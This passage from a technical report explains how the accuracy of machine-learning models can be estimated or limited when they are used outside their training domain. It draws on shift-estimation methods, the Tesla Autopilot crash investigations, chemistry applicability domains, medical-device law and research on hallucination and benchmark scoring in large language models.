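Under label shift, infection has become more common, but x is still "yes" for 90% of infected patients and 30% of uninfected patients. If π is the new share of infected patients, then 0.9π + 0.3(1 − π) = 0.84, so π = 0.9. Under covariate shift, patients with the same x are as likely to be infected as before, so 75% of new patients with "yes" are infected and 87.5% of those with "no" are not. The table shows the results for 100 new patients.

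| New patients | Label shift | Covariate shift |
|---|---|---|
| x is "yes", infected (prediction right) | 81 | 63 |
| x is "yes", not infected (wrong) | 3 | 21 |
| x is "no", not infected (right) | 7 | 14 |
| x is "no", infected (wrong) | 9 | 2 |
| Accuracy | 88% | 77% |

In both columns 84 patients have "yes" and 16 have "no", so the unlabelled data are identical. Unlabelled data from a million more patients would only confirm the 84%. Without either assumption, the accuracy could be anything from 0 to 100%.

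The general proof is similar. If only one relation is possible, the accuracy can be calculated. If two are possible, they must differ for some inputs. A classifier could answer "no" wherever the first relation makes "yes" more likely than the second does, and "yes" wherever the first makes "yes" less likely. It would then make more errors under the first relation, and the unlabelled data can't show which relation holds. The proposition is about methods meant to work for any classifier, since a particular classifier might happen to be equally accurate under both relations.

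Garg and colleagues conclude that finding a classifier's accuracy is in general as hard as finding the best possible classifier. In the clinic example, anyone who knew enough to compute the accuracy would also know whether to change the rule. Under label shift, 9 of the 16 patients with "no" are infected, so the clinic would do better to predict infection for everyone, which is right 90% of the time. Under covariate shift, it should keep its rule.

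Knowledge from outside the data can support one assumption over the other. If x is a symptom, the infection causes it, and a rise in "yes" answers probably means more infections, as in label shift. If x records contact with a sick person, the contact causes the infection, and covariate shift is the more natural assumption.

### Lost customers and lost records

Leest and colleagues produced the same ambiguity with public data from a music streaming service, where a model predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded listening can fall because people listen less, which makes them more likely to leave, or because a database fault replaces some people's activity with zeros, which does not.

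They simulated both and tried two estimators. Importance weighting, the standard correction for covariate shift, gives more weight to old customers who resemble the new ones. Optimal transport matches each new record with an old one and copies the old record's answer, assuming that only the way customers are recorded has changed. The table gives the average error in estimating the model's F1-score, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of leavers the model finds with the share of its warnings that are right.

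| What changed | Assuming no change in F1 | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| People listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Records were lost | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each estimator is accurate when its assumption holds, but otherwise its estimate is worse than assuming that nothing happened. The proposed remedy is to log faults in the data pipeline, reproduce them on old data with known answers, and reweight for any remaining change in the customers. This generally improved the estimates, but it requires a record of the faults.

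### Average thresholded confidence

Garg and colleagues also propose an estimator, average thresholded confidence (ATC), which often works despite their own proof. Let s(x) be a confidence score, such as the top softmax probability. Using labelled validation data from the old source, the developer chooses a threshold t so that

share of validation cases with s(x) < t = error rate on the validation data.

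The estimated error on the new source is then the share of new cases with s(x) < t. If validation accuracy is 90%, the developer sets t so that 10% of validation cases fall below it. If 25% of new cases fall below it, the estimated accuracy is 75%.

ATC can estimate accuracy correctly even if some cases below the threshold are right. Among 1,000 validation cases with 100 errors, 60 errors might fall below the threshold and 40 above it. The 100 cases below it then include 40 correct answers, which offset the 40 errors above it. The estimate is right on new data if these two counts are still equal to each other. Suppose that 250 of 1,000 new cases fall below the threshold, 150 of them wrong and 100 right, and that the model also makes 200 errors above it. ATC estimates 75% accuracy, but the true accuracy is 65%.

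A simpler method uses the model's average confidence as the accuracy estimate. In the clinic, a model with correct probabilities for the old data would give 75% confidence for "yes" and 87.5% for "no", which averages 77% over the new patients. This is the same answer as under covariate shift, so anyone who uses the method assumes covariate shift, even if they don't say so. Overconfidence also directly inflates the estimate. ATC is less affected because it uses only the order of the scores. Maaz, Qiao and colleagues (2023), in *On Orderings of Probability Vectors and Unsupervised Performance Estimation*, show that nearly all common confidence scores therefore give the same ATC estimate when there are two classes. For more classes, where the estimates can differ, they recommend using the top probability.

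Garg and colleagues prove that ATC is exact in one simple setting. A classifier relies on a sound feature and a misleading cue, and the only thing that changes is how often the two conflict. When they agree, the classifier is right and confident. All errors and all cases below the threshold come from conflicts, so both double if conflicts become twice as common. However, ATC can overestimate accuracy if the sound feature's range narrows.

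### How well it works

The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between estimated and true accuracy in tests by Garg and colleagues. "Difference of confidences" subtracts the drop in average confidence from the validation accuracy. "Two networks" estimates the error rate as the rate at which two separately trained networks disagree. The last three rows use broader classes made by grouping ImageNet's. A new subgroup is one that was missing from the training photographs, such as a breed of dog.

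| New source | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Two networks | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, newly collected photographs | 6.9 | 6.1 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| ImageNet, natural changes | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Cell images, new laboratory batches | 4.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| Living things, familiar subgroups | 10.5 | 10.1 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new subgroups | 26.1 | 25.7 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
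| Objects, new subgroups | 29.9 | 29.3 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

The paper reports a two- to fourfold gain over earlier methods, though the gain was about sevenfold for natural changes to ImageNet and almost nothing for the cell images. ATC also did best on new subgroups, which are a common form of out-of-domain use, but its estimates there were off by 11 or 18 points on average. That makes them a poor basis for deciding whether to keep a model running.

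*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in a broader comparison of ten estimators, including ATC, on 29 changes of source with 1,444 trained models. It measured how well each estimator ranked the models by accuracy on the new data, and called a rank correlation above 0.7 effective. ATC was effective on 19 of the 29 changes. Its correlation was 0.95 on artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs and 0.99 on a newly collected imitation of ImageNet, but 0.30 on tissue images from a new hospital and 0.05 on chest X-rays of women with disease. A hospital with a single model needs a good estimate of that model's accuracy more than a ranking, so these results are only indirectly relevant to it.

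Yu and colleagues suspect that confident reliance on misleading cues causes the worst failures. In one dataset of faces, most blond people in the training photographs are women, and models label blond men "not blond" with high confidence. No estimator was effective on that group. This is the same structural failure, and ATC cannot detect it because it counts confident errors as correct answers.

### Successors in 2025 and 2026

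One line of work gives up the best guess and looks for a safe lower limit. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (Rosenfeld and Garg, 2023) trains a "critic" classifier that contradicts the model as much as possible on new data but not on old data, much as Detectron does. The bound is

error on new data ≤ error on old data + (disagreement on new data − disagreement on old data) + a margin for chance.

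The model's errors are its disagreements with the correct rule. If that rule is the same in both sources, the bound holds as long as the critic's disagreement with the model rises at least as much from old data to new as the correct rule's does. Nobody can check this condition without labels, hence the "almost". Suppose a model has 5% error on old data, and a critic contradicts it on 3% of old cases and 18% of new ones. With 10,000 cases from each source and a 1% allowance for unlucky samples, the margin is 3.4 points, so the bound on the new error is 23.4%. With 1,000 cases from each, the margin is 10.7 points.

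*ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) makes this bound less pessimistic by training the critic not to disagree with the model on new inputs that resemble old ones. Across a range of image and text datasets, excluding models specially trained to make the two sources look alike, the new bound was 11.9 points from the true accuracy on average, compared with 15.3 for the earlier one. It was below the true accuracy, as a lower bound should be, in 93% of cases. ATC's estimates were closer, at 6.6 points on average, but they were too high in 71% of cases, so someone deciding whether a model is safe to use would probably prefer ODD's looser bound.

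The other line of work refines ATC. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) presents MOVAL, a tool that sets a separate threshold for each answer the model can give. If a skin classifier is right in 95% of the cases it labels "mole" but only 60% of those it labels "melanoma", 5% of the first group and 40% of the second should fall below their thresholds. This helps when some classes are rare, because models tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. MOVAL then averages three such estimators.

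On three classification tasks, the tool's average error was 3.1 points, against 4.9 for the best existing method. But 190 of the 197 changes tested were artificial corruptions of small photographs, and only seven involved skin images from other institutions. The tool's estimates of sensitivity (the share of real cases found) were still off by 15.8 points on average. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues designed it for new scanners and sites with similar patients. They accept that unlabelled data do not determine performance in general, and they advise checking a small labelled sample when the changes are more severe.

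*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) presents a method that uses the mix of correct answers in the training data as a fixed reference. Most of its estimates of the error rate were within ten percentage points of the true rate, and they stayed about as good when the detector's outputs shifted, while average confidence was more sensitive to the shift. The method also assumes that the new source has the same mix of correct answers, which would be doubtful for the clinic if infections had become more common.

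### What a few labelled cases buy

The direct solution is to pick some new cases at random and find out the correct answers. If the accuracy is about p, the number of cases needed for a 95% margin of m is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m².

Estimating an accuracy of around 80% to within ten points takes 62 labelled cases, to within five points takes 246, and to within two points takes 1,537. The formula requires no assumption about how the new source differs from the old one, and the total number of new cases hardly affects these numbers.

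This lets us judge the estimators by how many labelled cases it would take to match them. ATC's average error on new subgroups of living things was 11.4 points, and a random sample of about a dozen labelled cases does as well, whatever the true accuracy. Matching its 0.8-point error on natural changes to ImageNet might take as many as 2,500. Unlabelled data can therefore replace many labels when the change is mild but very few when it isn't, and we need labels to tell which situation we are in.

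The clinic needs fewer labels to answer a specific question, such as whether it faces label shift or covariate shift. Among patients with "no", the prediction is right for 44% under label shift and 87.5% under covariate shift. The clinic can test 20 of these patients and choose covariate shift if at least 14 predictions are right. As long as one of the two explanations is true, it will choose the wrong one less than 2% of the time.

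Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the inputs that a classifier most confidently identifies as new. In their experiments, labelling 0.1% to 1% of the sample was enough to give a good idea of the accuracy. Since these are the most unusual inputs, accuracy on them may be lower than accuracy overall. The method is therefore better suited to deciding whether a change detected by a shift test or D3M is harmful than to estimating overall accuracy.

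A small sample gives little information about small groups. If 5% of patients are children, a random sample of 246 patients will include about 12, so a hospital that wants to know how the model does on children has to sample them separately. Sensitivity is even harder to estimate. If 2% of patients have the disease, finding 246 who have it means randomly sampling about 12,300 patients.

The labelled sample also has to be random, and the cases whose labels arrive on their own rarely are. A bank learns whether people repay only if it lent them money, and it may learn of a fraud only if a customer complains. Accuracy on those cases can be high while the model fails on the rest, so someone has to choose cases at random in advance and pay to have them labelled.

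## The view that limits on use must be set outside the model

Checking a random sample of cases from a new source shows how often a model gets them wrong, but only after someone has started using it on that source. Many engineers and regulators want to prevent use outside a model's domain earlier, without relying on the model for a warning. They ask developers to state the conditions under which the model works, then look for a way to restrict its use to those conditions.

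A limit set outside the model can use information the model never receives. A chest X-ray model receives only pixels, but the hospital's records contain the patient's age. A driver-assistance system may work from camera images of the lane ahead, while the car's map shows whether other roads cross that lane.

### A car on the wrong kind of road

On 1 March 2019, a man was driving his Tesla Model 3 on US Highway 441 in Delray Beach, Florida. He switched on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, which held the car's speed and kept it in its lane. Ten seconds later, the car drove under the side of a truck crossing the highway, and he died. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* (2020) that neither the driver nor the car braked or steered away.

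The software gave no warning, and Tesla said it had designed the system to work this way. The cruise control held 69 mph because it detected no vehicle ahead in the same lane. Tesla had not designed the collision warning or the emergency brake to react to crossing traffic. The system had detected no steering by the driver for 7.7 seconds, but at that speed it would have displayed a reminder to hold the wheel only after about 25 seconds.

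Tesla had stated in the owner's manual that Autopilot was for limited-access highways without cross traffic. The five miles of road around the crash site had 34 side roads and driveways. The software did not enforce the limit, although such systems could already identify the type of road. Drivers could switch Autopilot on wherever the lane markings were good enough.

The NTSB named the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention as the probable cause of the crash, and Tesla's failure to restrict Autopilot to suitable conditions as a contributing factor. After a similar fatal crash in Williston, Florida, in 2016, the NTSB had asked Tesla and five other carmakers to build in such restrictions. It found the other five carmakers' replies acceptable, but Tesla did not formally respond. During another investigation, Tesla argued that these limits do not apply to a system that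 a driver supervises, because the driver decides where it is safe to use.

That argument depends on drivers paying attention, and the NTSB replies that people are poor at monitoring automation. *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), from the US car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), supports this. NHTSA investigators reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot had reportedly been in use. They could measure how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of the frontal collisions, and in 59 of these it had been visible for at least five seconds. One fatal crash, in Virginia in July 2023, closely resembled the two in Florida. A Tesla on a rural highway with cross traffic hit a turning truck.

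In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen the warnings to drivers. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 98.8% of them had received the fix by January 2026. But stronger warnings do not block the use of Autopilot on unsuitable roads. NHTSA opened an inquiry, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), into whether the fix addressed use in environments Tesla had not designed the system for. Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026) reports that a California judge ruled the name "Autopilot" misleading in December 2025, and that Tesla ended Autopilot in the US the following month.

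### Chemistry's applicability domain

Chemists have a formal procedure for stating where a model applies. They use models that predict a property of a compound, such as its toxicity, from descriptors, which are numbers that describe the molecule. Guidance from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) on validating such models for regulators requires the developer to define an applicability domain, the range of compounds for which the predictions are considered reliable.

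There is no single accepted way to calculate this domain. For linear models, a common choice is the leverage,

h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x.

X is a table with one row for each training compound, containing a 1 followed by the compound's descriptors, and x is the corresponding row for the new compound. A common rule places the compound outside the domain if h is greater than 3p/n, where p is the number of coefficients in the model and n is the number of training compounds.

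With two descriptors the formula becomes simpler. Let u and v be the new compound's descriptors, measured in standard deviations from the training average, and let ρ be the correlation between the descriptors in the training data. Then

h = 1/n + (u² − 2ρuv + v²) / ((n − 1)(1 − ρ²)).

Suppose a model predicts a molecule's toxicity from its size and fat solubility. Its developer trained it on 31 compounds, and the larger ones were generally more fat-soluble, with a correlation of 0.9. The model has three coefficients, so the threshold is 9/31, or 0.29.

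| New compound | Fat-solubility, u | Size, v | Leverage | Inside the domain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large and very fat-soluble | 2 | 2 | 0.17 | Yes |
| Small but fat-soluble | 1 | −1 | 0.70 | No |

The small compound is closer to the average on both descriptors, so it would pass a check of each descriptor's range. But its leverage is high because small, fat-soluble molecules were rare in the training data.

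In a linear model, the standard error of the fitted value is the typical size of the model's errors multiplied by √h, where h is the leverage. The higher the leverage, the less firmly the training data determine the prediction. As ρ approaches 1, the leverage of any pair of readings that differ grows without limit. In the greenhouse, the two thermometers always agreed, so ρ was 1. The owner could have learned from the old records alone that those records did not determine a prediction for a broken thermometer.

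The calculation has two weaknesses. Leverage is a rescaled Mahalanobis distance plus a constant, so it too can be low in an empty gap between two groups of training compounds. It also depends only on the descriptors. If a compound contains a toxic chemical group that neither size nor fat-solubility reflects, it has the same leverage as a harmless compound of the same size and solubility.

For an image model, the obvious descriptors are the network's own features, which cause the same problems here as they do for detectors. Chemists also rely on model outputs to judge where a model applies. In a 2008 comparison of toxicity models, Tetko, Sushko and colleagues found that the most reliable guide to the domain was the spread between the predictions of several models. The OECD's contribution is to require developers to say where a model applies if they want regulators to accept it.

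### Operational design domains

Engineers of automated vehicles call the equivalent an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions for which they designed a system. SAE International, which sets engineering standards, includes the type of road, the weather, the time of day and the traffic among these conditions. Unlike leverage, these are things a driver or an inspector can check without knowing anything about the network.

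Ford enforces part of its BlueCruise system's ODD in software, which allows hands-free driving only on roads that Ford has approved. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) praises this because it does not depend on drivers obeying a rule. Drivers can still use the hands-on version on most roads with suitable markings.

The same investigation shows that a limit on roads can still allow conditions a car may not be able to handle. In early 2024, two Fords in hands-free mode hit stationary vehicles on interstate highways at night, at over 70 mph, and three people died. One driver was distracted and the other was impaired and speeding, but neither car braked. Both cars were on approved roads. The NTSB concluded that the combination of stationary vehicles, darkness and highway speed was probably beyond what the cars' collision-avoidance systems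 could handle.

Ford could exclude night driving or lower the maximum speed, because software can check both before it allows hands-free mode. Ford can't exclude stationary cars in the same way, because nobody knows in advance where one will be. An operational design domain (ODD) works for conditions that someone can verify beforehand, but the system or the driver still has to detect hazards that arise during the drive.

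Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, object more fundamentally that engineers describe a domain in human terms such as rain, fog and road layout, while a network responds to patterns in arrays of numbers. Conditions that are hard for people may therefore be easy for the network, and vice versa. In their example, a standard object detector labelled street art on a building as a bus, an error that no list of weather and road types would have prevented by excluding that wall. They warn that refining the human description and testing more cases within it may mainly produce false confidence.

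They suggest examining the trained network to find out where it works, then building safeguards for the cases where it doesn't. They admit that they don't know whether this is feasible, and their short paper contains no experiment. The objection applies to some limits more than others. In Delray Beach, "no cross traffic" was a human description, and enforcing it would have kept Autopilot off that road. The patient's age is another crude description that works, since models built for adults do worse on children, whatever patterns the models respond to. Limits described in human terms can exclude large areas where a network is known to have problems, but they don't guarantee that it will work everywhere else.

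### Checking for the evidence inside the network

Aviation engineers have tried something close to Ryan and McDermid's suggestion. Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, has proposed guidance for machine learning in aircraft. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026), the guidance calls for monitoring a model's inputs, outputs and internal representation of the situation. Engineers can check inputs against the ODD and outputs by comparing several models, but they had no established method for monitoring the internal representation.

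Valentin and colleagues propose one for a network that finds the four corners of a runway in a camera image, so that other software can calculate the aircraft's position from them. They call an input "out of model scope" if the network's features lack the evidence its answer normally relies on. The network might not have found a runway even if the image is within the ODD and several models agree on it.

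The network divides each image into 256 patches and computes 384 features for each. The researchers used an algorithm to find 512 recurring patterns in these features, which they call atoms. A combination of at most eight atoms approximates the features of any patch.

The researchers then sorted the atoms by whether they related to the task. The training images came from four sources, including a flight simulator and satellite photographs, and the sources show runways in different visual styles. An atom that is about equally common in all four probably responds to something they share, such as runway markings. For each atom, the researchers divided the standard deviation of its frequency across the sources by its average frequency. An atom present in 10%, 11%, 9% and 10% of patches scores 0.07, while one present in 20%, 1%, 1% and 2% scores 1.35. They called the half with the lower scores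 "contentful" and the rest "stylistic".

The monitor checks which atoms are present in a summary of the image, weighted towards the patches that the network used to locate the corners. It estimates the probability that the input is in scope as

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + Σⱼ βⱼaⱼ)),

where aⱼ is 1 if atom j is present and 0 if not. The researchers required b to be zero or negative and every weight βⱼ to be zero or positive. Without evidence the monitor therefore leans towards rejecting the image, and each atom it finds can only count in favour of accepting it. Suppose b is −4 and the weights are 3 for a runway edge, 2 for threshold markings and 1 for a horizon. An image with all three gets 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 88%. One with only a horizon gets 5%.

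In the test, the monitor used 34 of the 512 atoms, 78% of them contentful, and had an AUROC of 0.96. The unfamiliar images were crops of the same photographs with all four runway corners outside the frame. The monitor therefore had to detect whether the runway was in the picture, which is much easier than recognising that fog or an unusual runway has made the answer inaccurate. The researchers also fitted the monitor to examples of these crops, an advantage ordinary detectors don't have, and did not compare it with a Mahalanobis distance or an ensemble.

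The division into content and style is also uncertain. If all four sources show clear skies, an atom that responds to clear sky will count as contentful. The share of reliance placed on contentful atoms did not explain the difference in accuracy between the network and a version without pretraining. The shares were about 82% and 80%, while the median errors were 1.9 and 3.2 pixels.

This kind of monitor checks whether the evidence is present, not whether the network interprets it correctly. A child's chest X-ray contains ribs, lungs and a heart, so it would probably pass a similar check in a model built for adult X-rays.

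### Requirements as clauses in a contract

The held-out test works like a contract about average performance on familiar data. Developers can add clauses about particular behaviour. One clause might require that, if two patients differ only in the stage of their cancer, the model never predicts better survival for the one with the more advanced cancer. For a model f whose output is the probability of survival, this means

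f(stage a, everything else) ≥ f(stage b, everything else) whenever a is earlier than b.

A stress test checks the clause on selected cases. For example, a tester could raise the recorded stage of real patients and look for predictions that improve. D'Amour and colleagues found in stress tests that models with equal held-out accuracy can differ greatly on such requirements.

Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, instead built clinicians' expectations into training. They used records of 85,432 Americans treated for prostate cancer to predict who would be alive ten years later. In their ordinary model, predicted survival sometimes rose with the stage of the tumour, when it should have fallen. They asked five clinicians which factors should always lower the chance of survival and, after discussing the answers with one specialist,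 settled on nine, including age, stage and other illnesses. They then trained a second model that could not violate these expectations.

Both models had an AUROC of 0.77, which here is the chance that a model gives a random survivor a better outlook than a random patient who died. The researchers also trained pairs of models on samples of between 100 and 8,000 patients, 300 times for each size. The constrained models did better with 100 or 200 patients and about equally well with more. The two kinds of model still made different predictions with the largest samples, but five clinicians could use their knowledge to decide which behaviour to require, without reducing accuracy.

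When the researchers reversed the constraints, so that a more advanced cancer could only improve the predicted outlook, accuracy fell at every sample size. The data thus leave some freedom, but not enough to fit every rule. However, a correct rule can also lower held-out accuracy, as would happen if a skin-lesion model were forbidden to use the doctor's ink marks.

The results do not show that the constrained model is safer elsewhere. Every test patient came from the same national database as the training patients, and all were diagnosed in 2004 or 2005. The clauses cover nine factors and specify only the direction of each factor's effect. A model could satisfy all of them and still give every patient from a new hospital a far too optimistic prognosis.

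Clinicians also had trouble recognising the model that followed their own rules. Six of them reviewed 216 patients and, for each, compared charts of the factors that had most influenced the two models' predictions. They preferred the constrained model 47.7% of the time, which is consistent with chance. They chose it more often when the models' explanations differed more, with the odds rising by about a third for each unit on the researchers' scale of difference. The models were trained on only 400 patients, and each clinician saw different cases, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well clinicians could judge models in use. It suggests that asking experts for rules beforehand works better than asking them to inspect the results.

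Constraints built into training have an advantage over stress tests because they hold for every input, while stress tests check only a sample. If a model breaks a rule for one patient in 1,000, a random sample of 100 patients has only about a 10% chance of including such a case. But both methods work only for rules that someone has thought of. Clinicians know that a higher disease stage means a worse prognosis, but nobody can list in advance everything that a new scanner might change in an image. Domain filtering with a second network can reject some inputs that nobody anticipated, but it misses unfamiliar images of the right type.

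### What the law requires

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, a device's intended purpose sets the limit of what its manufacturer has to prove. The intended purpose is the use that the manufacturer describes on the label, in the instructions, in advertising and in the clinical evaluation. The instructions must name the intended patients and users, where relevant. The manufacturer must also collect data on the device after selling it, and its clinical follow-up must look for systematic use outside the intended purpose.

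The EU AI Act of 2024 adds duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk, which include most medical AI that needs outside certification. The companies that develop or sell such a system must consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. They must tell buyers how accurate the system was in tests and which known circumstances could reduce that accuracy, and they must monitor its performance for as long as it is in use.

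Deployers, such as hospitals, have duties too. They must follow the instructions, monitor how the system performs and, where they control the input data, make sure it suits the intended purpose. If the instructions limit a model to adults, a hospital that used it on children would breach the first of these duties. None of them specifically requires a detector of unfamiliar inputs.

Lawmakers originally set the duties for most high-risk systems to start in August 2026, and those for AI in products that already need certification, such as medical devices, to start in August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. On either timetable, the duties do not yet apply to a typical diagnostic model in late 2026, so the medical-device rules govern it.

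In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration assesses a device for the use its maker states. Doctors may legally use it for something else, and they sometimes have good reasons. For example, a hospital may have no tool designed to find lung nodules in children. A tool designed for adults that finds some of them might be better than none if the doctor knows how many it misses.

American rules for driver assistance are looser. After the Williston crash, NTSB asked NHTSA to verify that carmakers confine these systems to suitable conditions. NHTSA replied that it had no plans to do so but would act if it found a defect. In letters from April 2026, NTSB (2026) still described an overall lack of federal guidelines for such systems and asked the Department of Transportation to issue them.

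### Limits that nobody enforces

A limit printed in a manual works only if the user reads it, remembers it and obeys it. The man who died in Delray Beach had researched Teslas for years before buying one, and he drove that road every day. The NTSB found in 2026 that unfamiliarity with the system had not been a factor in any of the crashes of this kind that it had investigated. Better instructions therefore probably would not have prevented these crashes.

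Software can easily enforce some limits. Medical image files usually include the patient's age and the scanner model, so a program could refuse a four-year-old's X-ray or an image from an untested machine before the network runs. This would prevent the most predictable out-of-domain uses without requiring better methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs. However, it would also refuse some cases the model would have gotten right, and a hospital that gets too many refusals may look for a way around them.

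Monitoring after release is meant to catch what the stated limits missed, but it works only if the manufacturer learns of failures. NHTSA found that Tesla mostly received automatic crash data only when an airbag or a similar device had deployed. Airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that US police record, and Tesla did not know of every crash involving Autopilot, even every severe one. A missed diagnosis triggers no automatic report, and a hospital may not discover it for years.

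## Can large language models tell when a task is beyond them?

A manufacturer can limit a lung-nodule detector to adults because the tool does one job, but a large language model has no such narrow purpose. Developers first pretrain it to predict the next word in a vast collection of text, then train it further to answer requests, a stage called post-training. People may use the same model to read a contract or a blood test. Nobody can list safe conditions for every such use, so users depend heavily on the model's own warnings.

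### The case for general models

Broad training removes many of the failures that affect narrow models. A cat-dog classifier has to label a fox as a cat or a dog, but a general model that accepts images has almost certainly trained on pictures of foxes and can name one. It also has no fixed list of answers, so it can write "I don't know" or ask for missing information, such as a patient's age.

The models' probabilities also contain information about their errors. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites 2022 research by Kadavath and others, who found that larger models could assess their own answers and were reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions.

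Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain why pretraining should have this effect. Let A be the set of statements to which a model gives more than some threshold probability. Let p̂(A) be the total probability that the model gives them, and p(A) the share of the training text that they make up. If p̂(A) is 30% and p(A) is 20%, the model is overconfident about these statements, and scaling their probabilities down slightly would reduce the pretraining loss. The slope of the loss as one changes the scaling factor is

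δ = |p̂(A) − p(A)|,

which is 0.1 here. Training moves the weights in whatever direction reduces the loss, so it should shrink this gap if the network can express the correction. The argument covers a single threshold, and only text like the training text.

Recent scores support the optimistic view. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark of factual questions about subjects such as law, health and software engineering. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, and in October 2026 the firm removed questions that had become too easy. The benchmark's hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model does not get right, including those it declines or answers only partially. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports a rate of 4% for two of Google's Gemini 4 models, so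 when these models do not give the right answer, they almost always decline or give a partial one.

OpenAI also reports progress. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026), the company's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, compared with 12.2% for the previous model. About three hours later, OpenAI changed the figures to 2% and 9.4%, saying it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimates. Both pairs show a large improvement, but the change between them makes clear that the rate depends on how OpenAI measures it.

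### Why a calibrated model still makes things up

Good calibration does not guarantee a cautious reply. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates the same probability. It is perfectly calibrated, since each date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. But the software then draws one date at random from those probabilities, and the reply states it in the same way as it would state Einstein's birthday, with no sign of the uncertainty.

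A user could gauge a large language model's uncertainty by asking the same question several times and comparing the answers, much as one compares the predictions of models in an ensemble. This works only for errors that vary between answers. If many training documents repeat the same false claim, the model will probably repeat it every time.

Kalai and colleagues prove how common such errors must be after pretraining, for facts that follow no pattern. Let s be the share of the N training examples whose question appears only once. Then, with a probability of at least 99%,

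error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where m is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question and δ is the calibration gap. Questions that appear once matter because their share indicates how much of the subject the training data missed altogether. If 20% of the examples are birthdays that appear once, N is 100 million and δ is zero, the bound is 0.200 − 0.005 − 0.015, or 18%.

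The bound includes δ, so a model can avoid these errors only by being poorly calibrated in this sense. Post-training can cause this miscalibration by moving probability from the 365 dates to "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. A program that answered from a database, used a calculator and replied "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. Whether a language model learns to decline the right questions depends largely on what its developers reward.

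### Scoring that rewards guessing

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's answer has a probability p of being right, a guess earns p points on average and declining earns none, so even a 1% chance is worth taking. If each error costs k points, a guess earns

p − k(1 − p),

which is positive only when p is greater than k/(1 + k). Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold t, setting the penalty at t/(1 − t) and stating both in the question. A threshold of 50% then gives a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 90% gives a penalty of 9. For 75% they print a penalty of 2, but their formula gives 3.

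Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Both answer 60 correctly with high confidence, and both have a 20% chance of getting each of the other 40 right. One model guesses on those 40, so on average it gets 68 right and 32 wrong overall. The other declines to answer them, so it gets 60 right and none wrong.

| Penalty for an error | Confidence needed to answer | Score of the model that guesses | Score of the model that declines |
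|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 68 | 60 |
| 1 | 50% | 36 | 60 |
| 3 | 75% | −28 | 60 |

When a benchmark doesn't penalize wrong answers, a model that guesses ranks higher than one that admits it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They argue that adding a few special tests for hallucination will not help much while the main tests still reward guessing. They also reprint OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which show that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards preferred replies. This fits their argument, but they did not compare models trained with and without such a penalty, so their evidence does not show how much of the problem comes from scoring.

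Artificial Analysis's benchmark penalises errors by subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79% right and a net score of 67, so it must get about 12% wrong and leave about 9% unanswered or partly answered. These rounded figures give a hallucination rate of about 57%, which means that it answers wrongly more than half of the questions it does not get right.

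The two Gemini models with a 4% hallucination rate must get fewer questions right than Fable 5.2, at most about 66%, because their net scores are no higher than those of the three leading Fable 5.2 entries. Which model is preferable depends on how harmful an error is. If each wrong answer lost 9 points, Fable 5.2's answers would score 79 − 9 × 12 = −29, while a model with a 4% hallucination rate that got only 40% right would score about 18. Fable 5.2 might decline to answer more often if the question stated the higher penalty.

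A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the benchmark, at 8%.

### Questions with no answer

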